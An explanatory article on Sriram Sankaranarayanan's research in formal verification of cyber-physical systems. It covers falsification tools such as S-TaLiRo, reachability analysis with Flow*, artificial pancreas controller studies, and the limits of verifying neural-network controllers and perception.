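# Sriram Sankaranarayanan on what formal verification can guarantee for autonomous systems

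## What a proof of safety covers, in Sankaranarayanan's account

Sriram Sankaranarayanan is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer system can and cannot do. Much of his research concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, such as cruise controls, insulin pumps and drone autopilots. Failures in these systems can injure or kill people, and testing covers only some of the situations they will encounter. A proof can cover infinitely many situations, but only those that someone has included in the mathematical model.

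Sriram Sankaranarayanan is a professor of computer science and associate dean for digital education at the University of Colorado Boulder, according to his university page. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2005 under Zohar Manna and Henny Sipma, worked at NEC's research labs in Princeton, and joined the Colorado faculty in 2009. He built Flow*, a tool that tries to prove that a system is safe, with Xin Chen and Erika Ábrahám. He also worked with Georgios Fainekos and others on S-TaLiRo, which searches for unsafe behavior.

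In Sankaranarayanan's account, a safety guarantee applies to a mathematical model. It guarantees only that the model meets a stated specification, meaning a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, when the model starts in one of a stated set of states, receives inputs from a stated range, and runs for no longer than a stated time. This summary condenses his position, but each limit appears in the definitions that he and his co-authors use.

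### Proof and counterexample

Sankaranarayanan set out the basic vocabulary with Jyotirmoy Deshmukh of the University of Southern California in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which divides a system into three models. The plant is the physical process, usually described by differential equations. The controller is the software that reads the sensors and decides what the plant should do. The environment model holds the assumptions about outside influences such as wind, meals or other drivers. Together they form a closed loop, with each part affecting the next. The paper treats the plant and the controller as deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in the environment model, and a proof does not cover any disturbance left out of that model.

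One of their examples is a house with a thermostat. The heater comes on when the room is five degrees below the target and goes off at five degrees above it, and a few equations describe the heat flowing in and leaking out. The question is whether the room, starting at 27°C, can ever fall to 10°C if the outside temperature stays between −20 and 50°C and changes by no more than 5°C an hour. With a time limit added, the question has everything a guarantee needs. But a proof that the room can't get that cold would not cover a night at −25°C. It also would not apply to a house with an open window, because the equations don't include one.

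Now let M be the closed-loop model, X₀ the set of starting states, u an input signal over the chosen stretch of time, and y = M(x₀, u) the behaviour that results. The specification φ is either true or false of each pair (u, y). The paired definitions are then:

- **Verification:** prove that φ(u, y) is true for every x₀ in X₀ and every permitted u.
- **Falsification:** produce one x₀ in X₀ and one permitted u for which φ(u, y) is false.

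For any given model and specification, either a proof or a counterexample is possible, but not both. In practice, the search for each can fail, because both searches are best-effort. If a verifier finds no proof, the model may contain a real violation, or the method may be too coarse to find a proof that exists. If a falsifier finds no counterexample, there may be none, or the search may never have tried the right input. In *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the slides of a 2016 talk, Sankaranarayanan noted "No correctness proofs" for falsification and captioned the approach "Lower Expectations, Throw away the Baby".

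Falsification is still more systematic than guessing. S-TaLiRo scores each simulated run by its trace robustness, which measures how far the run stayed from breaking the specification and is negative if the run broke it. If the specification is that the room stays above 10°C, the trace robustness is the lowest room temperature during the run minus 10, so a run with a low of 12°C scores 2. An optimiser changes the inputs to lower the score, and any run that scores below zero is a counterexample.

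The search can miss a violation for two reasons. The score may have many local low points, and the optimiser can settle in the wrong one. Also, a real input can change at any instant, which leaves infinitely many signals to try, so the tool searches a simpler family, such as signals that stay constant between evenly spaced moments. The search will then miss any violation that depends on a quick change between two of those moments, however long it runs.

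### What random runs miss

In their 2022 survey, *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that falsification has had more success in industry than proof has. They still argue for exhaustive analysis, using a small made-up hybrid automaton as an example. A hybrid automaton is a system with several modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping between them. This one has four modes, three state variables, only linear equations, and a disturbance that can take any value between −0.25 and 0.25. They ran 5,000 simulations from random starting points in a small box in the first mode, and six reached the second mode.

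Six in 5,000 is 0.12%. At that rate, a tester who made 100 random runs would have about an 89% chance of missing the second mode (0.9988 to the power of 100), and would need roughly 2,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Six is a small count, so the true rate could easily be half or double 0.12%. Nothing in the example makes the second mode dangerous, but if it were, most modest test campaigns would miss the danger, even though the system can be described in half a page.

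Larger systems can be far worse. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. A hundred million runs without a violation do support the claim, with 95% confidence, that violations occur in fewer than about three in 100 million runs when inputs are drawn the same way. They don't show that there are no violations.

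### Computing every reachable state

The exhaustive alternative is reachability analysis. Given a hybrid system, a starting set, an unsafe set and a time limit T, it asks whether any run leads from the starting set into the unsafe set before T. Simulations follow one run at a time. Most of the methods in the survey move a whole set of states forward instead. For a system with linear equations it goes roughly like this:

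1. Wrap the starting set in a shape that is easy to compute with, such as a box, a polytope or an ellipsoid.
2. Choose a small time step δ and compute a set Ω₀ that is certain to contain every state the model can pass through between time 0 and δ.
3. Push the set forward one step at a time with the rule Ωᵢ = e^(Aδ)Ωᵢ₋₁ ⊕ V. The matrix exponential e^(Aδ) moves each point to where the undisturbed equations would carry it in time δ. The second part, ⊕ V, widens the result by the most that disturbances could add in one step.
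4. Wherever a set meets the condition for a change of mode, compute the states just after the jump and carry on from them in the new mode.
5. Stop when the steps have covered the time up to T, and check whether any of the sets overlaps the unsafe set.

Together, the sets form an over-approximation of the reachable set. They contain all of it, and usually more, because each step rounds outwards. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, this proves that no run of the model reaches an unsafe state up to time T. An overlap is inconclusive, because the overlapping states may be reachable or the rounding may have added them. The method can therefore identify only unsafe states that the model might reach. It cannot supply a real counterexample, with a starting state and an input that an engineer could replay.

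In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) give an example small enough to check by hand. They take the equation x′ = x², with x starting anywhere between 1 and 1.25 and running for an eighth of a time unit. They enclose the solutions in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial with an error margin around it and which Flow* also uses. For a starting value z, the polynomial is z + z²t and the margin is ±1/8. To justify the margin, one first assumes it, then feeds every curve inside it through the differential equation. The resulting curves differ from the polynomial by between about −0.05 and +0.08. Because this range is inside the assumed ±0.125, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solutions lie inside the margin too.

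The top of this enclosure is about 1.57, which proves that x never reaches 1.6. If the danger zone began at 1.5, the enclosure would overlap it and the analysis would be inconclusive, even though the system would be safe, since the exact solution, x₀/(1 − x₀t), peaks at about 1.48. Most systems of interest have no exact solution to compare with, so a user who sees an overlap cannot tell whether the system is unsafe or the enclosure is too loose. A smaller time step or a polynomial of higher degree would tighten the enclosure and could settle the question. Chen and Sankaranarayanan concede that such settings make a vast difference to the speed and tightness of results in "our own tool Flow*".

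They also defend proving safety only over a limited period. Many failures show up early if they show up at all. A model whose uncertain parameters vary over time may also not be valid indefinitely, so a proof for all time might not apply to the real system.

### Why the tools approximate

Nobody can compute the reachable set exactly and always get a yes or a no, except for simple classes of system. A problem is undecidable when no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every instance, and reachability becomes undecidable with little added complexity. Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli considered systems that move at a constant velocity within each region of space and change velocity only at the borders. An algorithm can decide reachability for these systems when they have two state variables, but not when they have three. Reachability is also decidable for systems whose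 only continuous variables are clocks, provided that the software only resets the clocks and compares them with fixed numbers, but allowing even one clock to pause can make it undecidable. For nonlinear differential equations, reachability is undecidable even without switching.

In his 2016 talk, Sankaranarayanan gave the name "Murphy's Law for Hybrid Systems" to the observation that once a class of systems is rich enough to include interesting examples, its verification problems are undecidable. People can still settle the question for a particular system, and regularly do, but no tool can succeed on every system in the class. Over-approximation is one way to work within this limit. The tool may fail to reach an answer, but when it reports "safe", that should be correct.

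That "should" assumes the software is correct. In November 2026, Qian and Platzer tested this by re-examining 17 computations from three reachability tools. They used a proof checker they had written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. All eight computations from Ariadne passed. All four from Flow* and all five from JuliaReach failed because their error margins did not satisfy the condition meant to justify them. An enclosure can still be correct without meeting that condition, but Qian and Platzer know of no argument showing that these nine are.

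They then found an outright mistake, again with x′ = x². For starting values between 7/8 and 9/8 and a run of 1/1024 of a time unit, Flow* returned the verdict SAFE for an upper limit of about 1.12624, but the run that starts at 9/8 exceeds that limit by about 0.00000005. Few engineers would care about so small an excess, but a verifier's errors are supposed to fall on the safe side, and this error did not. Qian and Platzer stress that they are not criticising the tools. They want tools to export their reasoning so that a separate checker can confirm it. Until that is routine, a guarantee also depends on the correctness of the program that produced it, a condition that follows from Qian and Platzer's results and is missing from the definitions above.

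### "Are we there yet?"

In their survey, Chen and Sankaranarayanan write that reachability analysis has "gone places without yet arriving at a destination". Progress is clearest for linear systems, where they consider the methods mature. Tools have handled purely linear models with more than a billion state variables, linear models with mode switches and hundreds of variables, and nonlinear models with tens. Neural networks in the loop add other difficulties.

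The verdict still looks fair at the end of 2026. Qian and Platzer took ten nonlinear safety problems, the largest with seven state variables, from a decade of the field's annual tool competition. For two of the ten, they found no settings that let any of their three tools prove safety. Their results are partial because they looked only at polynomial equations, but they suggest that the problem is not solved.

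Chen and Sankaranarayanan also point to the difficulty of translating engineers' models into a form that verification tools accept. Control engineers build their models in Simulink and Stateflow, graphical packages with many features, while the tools work on hybrid automata. In 2019 Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan had already listed features that many of the tools could not handle, including lookup tables and gain scheduling, in which a controller changes its settings with the operating conditions. One tool, C2E2, accepts some Stateflow models directly, and the survey calls for more work of that sort. Without it, somebody has to rebuild the model for the tool, and the proof then holds for the rebuilt model. If the rebuilt model leaves out a lookup table, the guarantee does not carry over to the engineers' original design.

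## Automated insulin delivery: proofs and counterexamples about a model of a patient

An artificial pancreas doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make it. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, a control algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The patient's body is the plant, the algorithm is the controller, and meals and sensor errors belong to the environment model. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's 670G, which automates part of the dosing.

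Too much insulin can push blood glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), a condition called hypoglycaemia that can cause seizures, coma or death. Too little leaves glucose above 180, which over time damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves. Levels that stay above 300 can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can also kill.

*Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, 2019), a review that Sankaranarayanan co-wrote, compares the control problem to driving a car with a sticky accelerator and no brakes. Insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect and stays active for three to five hours. The pump can't take back a dose, so it can only stop delivering insulin until the liver releases enough glucose to raise blood glucose again.

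### A patient made of equations

Sankaranarayanan's group mostly tested controllers on the Dalla Man model, a set of differential equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. In his 2016 talk, he said the model has about 11 state variables (ten in the papers) and about 30 "patient parameters", which differ from person to person. The FDA accepts a simulator built on this model as a substitute for animal trials.

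Researchers normally use such a simulator to run a fixed meal schedule on many virtual patients and report averages, such as the share of time spent in the healthy range. In *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* (2015), Cameron, Fainekos, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead searched for the worst night possible in the model.

They tested a PID controller, a standard design that they rebuilt from published descriptions. Every five minutes it computes

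r = Kₚ(G − G₀) + Kᵢ·E + K_d·D − γ·IOB

where G is the sensed glucose, G₀ is the target of 100 mg/dl, E is the accumulated error, D is the rate of change and IOB is the insulin still active from earlier doses. The pump delivers r, or nothing if r is negative, up to a fixed maximum. Cameron and colleagues set the gains (the K's and γ) by trial and error, and they note that better tuning would improve the results.

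### Searching for the worst night

The search used S-TaLiRo, with glucose taking the place of the room temperature in the thermostat example. For the specification "glucose stays above 70 mg/dl", the trace robustness is

ρ = min over t of (G(t) − 70)

so a night with a low of 74 scores +4 and a night with a low of 66 scores −4. The score is also a safety margin. If a night scores +4, any other night whose glucose stays less than 4 mg/dl away from it at every moment also meets the specification.

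The tool scores rules about duration similarly. One specification forbids glucose from staying above 240 for three hours. The tool finds the lowest glucose value in each three-hour window, then subtracts the highest of these values from 240. A negative result means that glucose stayed above 240 for a whole window.

The simulated night starts at 7 pm. The patient eats a dinner of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate within the first hour and perhaps a snack later, and takes a manual dose of insulin with each. Every sensor reading can be wrong by up to 20 mg/dl in either direction. That gives the optimiser nearly 130 numbers to choose. Cameron and colleagues checked six specifications:

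| Specification | Result | Worst run found | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose never below 70 mg/dl | No violation found | Low of about 75 | About 3,200 s |
| Glucose never above 350 | Violated | High of 472 | Under 5 s |
| No insulin from the controller at 90 or below | Violated | Insulin delivered at 90 or below | About 90 s |
| Glucose not above 200 at wake-up | No violation found | 180 at wake-up | About 3,500 s |
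| No three-hour stretch above 240 | Violated | Longer than three hours above 240 | Under 3 s |
| No 150-minute stretch at 70 or below | No violation found | 150 minutes at 85 or below | About 3,550 s |

Sankaranarayanan's talk covered the first five and gave the computing time as about 3.5 hours. The times in the paper add up to just under three hours for all six.

The environment model explains some of these results. It allows the patient at most 0.01 units of insulin per gram of carbohydrate, so a 150-gram dinner gets at most 1.5 units. Kumar's 2016 master's thesis, *Formal verification of Artificial Pancreas*, which Sankaranarayanan supervised, allowed 0.05 to 0.2 units per gram, or 7.5 to 30 units for the same dinner. Very high glucose is expected with so little insulin at dinner. The search also didn't include large mealtime overdoses, so the absence of glucose values below 70 is weak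 evidence that the controller prevents lows.

The sensor errors matter too. If true glucose is 85 and the sensor reads 20 too high, the controller receives 105, which is above its target, and may well deliver insulin.

Another reason to give little weight to the three searches that found nothing is that, in each, the run closest to a violation came from uniform random sampling rather than a guided optimiser. Random sampling covers very little of a 130-dimensional space, even in an hour.

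### A controller with a clinical record

Kumar tested the actual software of a controller, an earlier version of which had been through clinical trials. Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues (2017) published the work as *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*. The controller forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy readings. It stops the pump when the forecast is too low and adds insulin when it is high.

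S-TaLiRo found violations of eight of the ten specifications. In one run, the pump resumed insulin while glucose was below 70. In another, it shut off while glucose was above 300. On one simulated night, the patient became hypoglycaemic under automatic control but would have stayed above 80 without it, given the same meals and manual doses. Doctors can't easily make that comparison, because a patient never starts two nights in exactly the same state, but a simulator can start both from the same point.

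Kumar traced most of the violations to sequences of sensor errors that led the filter to a wrong forecast. The suggested fixes were to retune the filter and to require glucose to rise past a minimum level before insulin resumes. Kumar cautioned that the search could set each sensor error freely, whereas real errors follow more regular patterns. Kumar also cautioned that the patient model left out the body's defences against low glucose, such as the hormone glucagon, so it may be least accurate at low glucose, where the danger is greatest.

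According to Kumar, patients in the trials spent more time in the healthy range. This is consistent with the violations the search found. The trials measured how a limited number of patients did over ordinary nights, while the search was for single bad nights, without estimating how common they are. A controller can help most patients and still fail on a rare pattern of sensor errors. To connect the two results, somebody would have to count how often the harmful patterns occur in real sensor records.

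### Twelve hours of proof

To obtain a proof, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) studied a much simpler controller in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*. The controller switches between five fixed insulin rates as the sensed glucose crosses set levels. They proposed it as a benchmark for verification tools, not as a design for patients.

In the scenario, the patient starts with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dl, eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate and then fasts for 12 hours. Sensor readings can be off by up to 10 mg/dl. The controller acts every five minutes, 144 times in all. When the set of reachable states spans a switching level, Flow* splits it and follows each insulin rate separately. To limit the number of pieces, it merges those from the same moment into one box, which can add states that the model never reaches. A run took about four or five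 minutes.

Chen and colleagues tried two sets of insulin rates and proved that glucose never falls below 70 with either. The second set delivers more insulin at every level except the lowest, and for that set they also proved that glucose never rises above 300. They could not prove this for the first set, although no simulation reached 300. They did not prove for either set that glucose would be back between 70 and 180 by morning.

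Chen and Sankaranarayanan opened their 2022 survey with the same case. They show two instances of the controller, one that provably keeps glucose below 260 mg/dl and one for which the analysis could not establish that bound. The survey gives the period as 24 hours, but the 2017 study it cites covered 12 hours (720 minutes).

Failing to prove the 260 bound does not show that the second instance is unsafe. Some permitted combination of meal, starting level and sensor errors may really take the patient past 260, or the excess may come entirely from rounding and merging.

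Even the successful proofs cover only a single virtual patient, because they use one published set of patient parameters. They also replace the original equations for digestion with a simpler curve, which peaks at about 0.10 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten. Chen and colleagues report that this curve stays within about 0.03 of the original, which is nearly a third of the peak. They considered the difference small enough to leave out of the analysis, since the original equations are themselves a fit to error-prone laboratory measurements. That is a fair point about modelling, but the proofs hold for the simpler curve and do not automatically carry over to the Dalla Man model.

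### When the patient model is wrong

All of these results depend on model fidelity, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches the real system's. One way to improve fidelity is to build the model from patients' own records. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis* (2018), Kushner, Bortz and colleagues did this with linear equations and a stated range of error, using about 40 nights of data from each of nearly 50 patients.

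They then analysed the PID design again. The 2019 review by Kushner and colleagues reports that the published tuning rule left glucose below 70 for 85% of the time on average and in the healthy range for only 15%, while a new tuning rule raised the time in range to 85%. Cameron and colleagues had earlier searched for nearly an hour without finding a case where glucose fell below 70 under the same design. The two studies tuned the controller differently, so the patient model may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who knew only the earlier result would have misjudged the published rule.

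Neural networks can also learn from patient records and capture relationships that linear equations miss, but some of the relationships they learn may be wrong. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, tested whether networks conform to a basic fact of physiology, that more insulin must not raise glucose if everything else stays the same. A controller that relied on a network without this property might give insulin to a patient whose glucose was already dangerously low.

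A network can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. People take large doses of insulin just before they eat, and then the meal raises their glucose. Records of meals are unreliable, so the networks received only glucose and insulin values, and in such data a large dose often comes before a rise. The researchers removed sequences with a meal in the hour to be predicted, but this did not solve the problem.

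They trained small networks on data from a clinical trial (the paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one place and 29 in another). Each network took the past 30 minutes of glucose and insulin values and predicted glucose an hour ahead. To test a network N, they compared two copies of it. The copies received identical inputs, except that one insulin value was higher in the second copy by some amount ε of up to 0.1 units. They then computed the largest possible value of

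z = N(x with extra insulin ε) − N(x)

over every input x in a stated range. If the largest z is zero or less, extra insulin at that point never raises the prediction, and this is a proof for the whole range. If it is positive, the solver returns an example. The range allowed glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dl, with changes of at most 25 between readings.

Two of the three network designs failed. One was a plain network, and the other processed glucose and insulin separately at first. The second layout came from the group's earlier work on insulin control, *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dl.

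The researchers acknowledged that their first examples looked unrealistic, so they repeated the test with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial data. The worst cases were almost as bad. In one, glucose had drifted from 81 to 72 and then dropped to 43 in five minutes. The split network predicted 181 an hour later, but 208 with an extra 0.1 units of insulin. The five-minute drop is steeper than the first test allowed and could be a sensor fault, but a device in use would have to handle sensor faults too.

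Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal this. The typical error (root mean square) was 46 mg/dl for the plain network and 47 for the split one, compared with 56 for assuming that glucose would not change. These scores are modest, but the network that passed the test did no better, at 46.

That third network had the split layout plus a restriction on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. Weights from the insulin inputs could not be positive, and the later weights could not be negative. Whenever training pushed a weight past its limit, the program set it back to zero. More insulin therefore has either a lowering effect or no effect along every path from an insulin input to the output, so it cannot raise the prediction. The network was slightly less accurate than the plain one, with 61% of its predictions within 20% of the true value, compared with 63%.

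This remedy guarantees the direction of the effect but not its size. A network whose prediction did not depend on insulin at all would also pass, because more insulin would never raise the prediction. Kushner and colleagues found that the restricted network responded less to insulin than the other two. A controller also has to predict how far a dose will lower glucose, and the test does not check that.

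### The case for lower expectations

The insulin studies show what engineers gain from the "Lower Expectations" of Sankaranarayanan's 2016 slide. S-TaLiRo worked on a controller's real software and needed only a simulator, whereas the proof needed a five-rate controller and a simplified model of digestion. A falsifier also gives engineers a particular night to replay when fixing the controller. Chen and Sankaranarayanan call the approach a form of "smart fuzz-testing", after the practice of feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks.

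Falsification is more likely to miss a violation as patient models become more faithful, a problem the 2019 review calls "simulation explosion". A more detailed model takes longer to simulate and has more possible behaviours to explore, so the same computing time covers a smaller share of them. The review also acknowledges that formal methods had so far been "mostly irrelevant" to the development of artificial pancreas controllers, so any success falsification had in industry had apparently not extended to this field by 2019.

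In his keynote at VMCAI 2025, a verification conference, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, Sankaranarayanan's co-author on the 2019 paper about proof and testing, described a way to work without a model of the plant. Sankaranarayanan chaired the session. Deshmukh said that statistical methods can give provable but only probabilistic guarantees for systems with neural networks as controllers. In his abstract, he acknowledged that such methods may give up the hard guarantees of formal tools, but suggested that their results could still help to start a more rigorous analysis.

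For insulin, a guarantee of this kind would depend on the nights included in the data rather than on the Dalla Man equations. In the records that Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton used, only 6% of the glucose readings were in the hypoglycaemic range. A statistical guarantee based on such records would have the least evidence at the glucose levels where a wrong dose is most likely to kill.

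## Neural networks as controllers: the problems of size and specification

The networks in the insulin studies only predicted glucose. Other neural networks act as controllers, which receive the state of the plant or raw sensor data and output the next command. Sankaranarayanan has worked on proofs about such controllers since about 2017, often with Souradeep Dutta. Two problems limit these proofs. Many networks are too large for the tools, and when a network processes camera images, nobody has a precise statement of which outputs are correct.

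### Bounding what a network can output

To verify a network on its own, a tool takes a set of possible inputs and tries to prove a claim about the output for all of them. The two-copy insulin test was a proof of this kind. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, including Sankaranarayanan, 2017) addresses the more basic problem of finding, for a given region P of inputs, an interval that contains every output of the network and overshoots the true range by at most a small tolerance δ at either end.

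Their networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so at any moment it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But 500 units have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ on/off patterns, far too many to check one at a time. The group's tool, Sherlock, therefore alternates between a cheap search and an expensive one:

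1. Start at some input in P and move uphill, using linear programming within each region where no unit switches, until the output stops improving. Call that output u.
2. Ask a solver whether any input in P gives an output of at least u + δ.
3. If the solver finds one, go back to step 1 and climb from there.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, u + δ is an upper bound for every input in P.

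Each return to step 1 raises u by at least δ, so the process has to end. The same procedure gives the lower bound if it minimizes instead of maximizing.

Step 2 uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A unit with total a and output z gets a switch t, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints, where M is a very large number:

z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a + Mt, z ≤ M(1 − t)

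Setting t = 0 forces z = a, and setting t = 1 forces z = 0. The solver may have to try many combinations of switches, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially.

Sherlock's results depended heavily on the kind of network. Dutta and colleagues generated random networks with 250 units and ten inputs, and gave Sherlock 20 minutes for each. It solved 99 out of 100 when 5% of the possible connections were present, 8 out of 100 at 20%, and none at 50%. Yet it took less than ten minutes on a trained network with 1,500 units, where another solver, Reluplex, ran out of time after an hour. The trained network had only two inputs, which probably made it easier to analyze.

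They also bounded the output of a network they trained to steer a nonlinear plant with three state variables. The network had hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, and its command stayed between about −2.69 and 3.00 for every state in the chosen box. An engineer could use such a bound to show that the network's commands never exceed what a motor can deliver. The bound does not show that the plant stays safe, because it doesn't show which command the network gives in each state, and a controller that always pushed the wrong way could have the same range.

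### Following the loop step by step

Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe the usual way to analyse the closed loop. The controller acts at fixed intervals, and for each interval the tool does two things:

1. It computes a set that contains every command the network could give for the current set of states.
2. It advances the plant through the interval from those states, under those commands, to get the next set of states.

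Suppose, for example, that the network outputs u = −0.5x and the plant's next state is x + u. Each step then halves x, so a system that starts between −1 and 1 settles towards zero. But a tool that passes only ranges from one step to the next would add u's range, [−0.5, 0.5], to x's range, [−1, 1], and get [−1.5, 1.5]. This range is too wide because it includes the case x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the network outputs −0.5 at x = 1.

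| Step | True range of x | x and u treated as independent | u kept as −0.5x, give or take 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.51, 0.51] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] | [−0.275, 0.275] |

By the tenth step, the independent calculation gives a range of about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. The third column also gives the exact ranges for a different controller, u = +0.5x, which makes x grow by half at every step. Because the tool discards the link between x and u, it computes the same ranges for both controllers and can't distinguish the good one from the bad one.

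Taylor models preserve the dependence of u on x. In the closed-loop successor to Sherlock, published in 2019, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan replaced the network with a polynomial in the plant's state plus an error margin. Flow* already used this form for the plant, so it could carry the dependence through the whole calculation. The last column of the table assumes a network that the polynomial −0.5x matches to within 0.01. From a starting value x₀, the state is 0.5x₀ ± 0.01 after one step and 0.25x₀ ± 0.025 after two, because the margins on x and u add up even where the real errors would partly cancel. The range is still slightly too wide, but it shrinks as it should.

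Passing polynomials instead of plain ranges takes much more computation. A general polynomial of degree four has 70 coefficients if the plant has four state variables and 1,820 if it has twelve, and the tool needs one polynomial for each state variable. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that passing plain ranges is often fast because it can use well-engineered existing tools, but that it may overestimate badly when the plant is nonlinear or the starting set is large.

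### Has the gap in size closed?

In *Reaching Out Towards Fully Verified Autonomous Systems* (Springer, 2019), Sankaranarayanan, Dutta and Sergio Mover judged that state-of-the-art networks were 100 or 1,000 times larger than the best verification tools could handle. The state-variable counts in the 2022 survey measure the size of the plant, not the network. A large plant or a large network can make a controller hard to verify.

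Tools for verifying neural networks on their own have improved considerably. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks with up to 138 million parameters, which are the weights and constants set during training. Sherlock's 1,500-unit network had about 315,000. But a listing shows only that the organisers posed a problem, not that any tool solved it. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, accounts for 18 of the 3,618 problems, and some of those concern changes to a single pixel.

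Most of the properties are also modest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes checks that a small change to an image does not change its label, that a prediction error stays within bounds, or that a larger input gives a larger output. Newer designs are harder to verify. The team that proposed the competition's vision transformers, a type of image network, cut them down to two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

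The competition also doesn't establish how far to trust the winning tools. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claimed proof unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample. That rule is sensible for a contest, but it means nobody checks the proofs themselves. Qian and Platzer want that kind of checking for reachability tools.

Closed-loop problems are much smaller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. One of the tools, CROWN-Reach, combines a leading network verifier with Flow*. Another, CORA, proved the specification in 14 of 23 cases, found violations in seven and left two undecided. These are some of its results:

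| Benchmark | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 of 500 units | Proved | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | Proved | 33 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | Proved | 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | Proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | Undecided | 95 s |

As in the small example above, simulated runs of the docking system looked stable, but the computed set of states grew explosively. In another benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of the original volume.

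How a network is trained can apparently matter more for verification than its size. The two navigation controllers have the same number of units, but CORA verified the second, which was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the first. An engineer who wants a proof may do better to train a smoother network than to wait for a faster verification tool.

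The gap has largely closed for controllers with a few hundred units and a handful of state variables as input, when the question is whether the plant stays in a safe region or reaches a goal within seconds. It has narrowed for image networks when the question is how they respond to small changes in given images. It remains wide for a vehicle that steers by camera. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, that perception networks can have billions of parameters, which puts most realistic ones out of reach of verification.

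### What is a valid image?

Specification would remain a problem even with a faster verification tool. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan noted in 2019 that it is hard to write any specification for a perception component, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A controller's specification can refer to distances and speeds, but one for a pedestrian detector would have to state which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

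Sankaranarayanan, Dutta and Mover put specification first among their four challenges in 2019. The others were scale, recurrent networks (which have an internal memory), and predicting failures early enough for a runtime monitor to act. They argued that a specification for perception must say what a valid image is, in a logic that the tools accept. That requires a model of the scene and a model of how the sensor records it. Small movements of the vehicle make this harder because they can change the image drastically. They also listed the substitutes that researchers were using, all of which have developed since.

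The most common specification is local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a chosen image leave its label unchanged. Sherlock could prove this in simple cases. For one handwritten 5, Dutta and colleagues let a block of 5 by 10 pixels in the top left corner vary. They proved that the score for "5" stayed at 9.62 or more while every other digit stayed at 5.71 or less. The proof applies only to changes in that corner of that image, not to another person's 5, and it assumes the original label was right. Moving the camera two metres back from a road sign may change almost every pixel, so robustness around the first photograph need not cover the second.

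Another substitute is to simplify the sensor. In 2019 Sankaranarayanan and his co-authors pointed to work by Yasser Shoukry and others that reduced a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, to a finite set of angles in a room with fixed obstacles. Chen and Sankaranarayanan still called this line of work very promising in 2022. Mitra and colleagues describe later versions for cameras. One method builds a synthetic scene out of triangles and groups together the positions from which the camera would record the same image, so the tool processes each image only once. It took about an hour on the largest scenes, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A real street has far more detail, although a later refinement of the method scales substantially better.

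Researchers can use a generative model instead of drawing the scene by hand. They train a network to produce a plausible camera image from the vehicle's position and a few extra numbers that represent variation in the surroundings, then join it to the controller. For an aircraft taxiing on a runway, the combined network has four inputs: distance from the centre line, heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. Existing tools can handle that many. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which excludes fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

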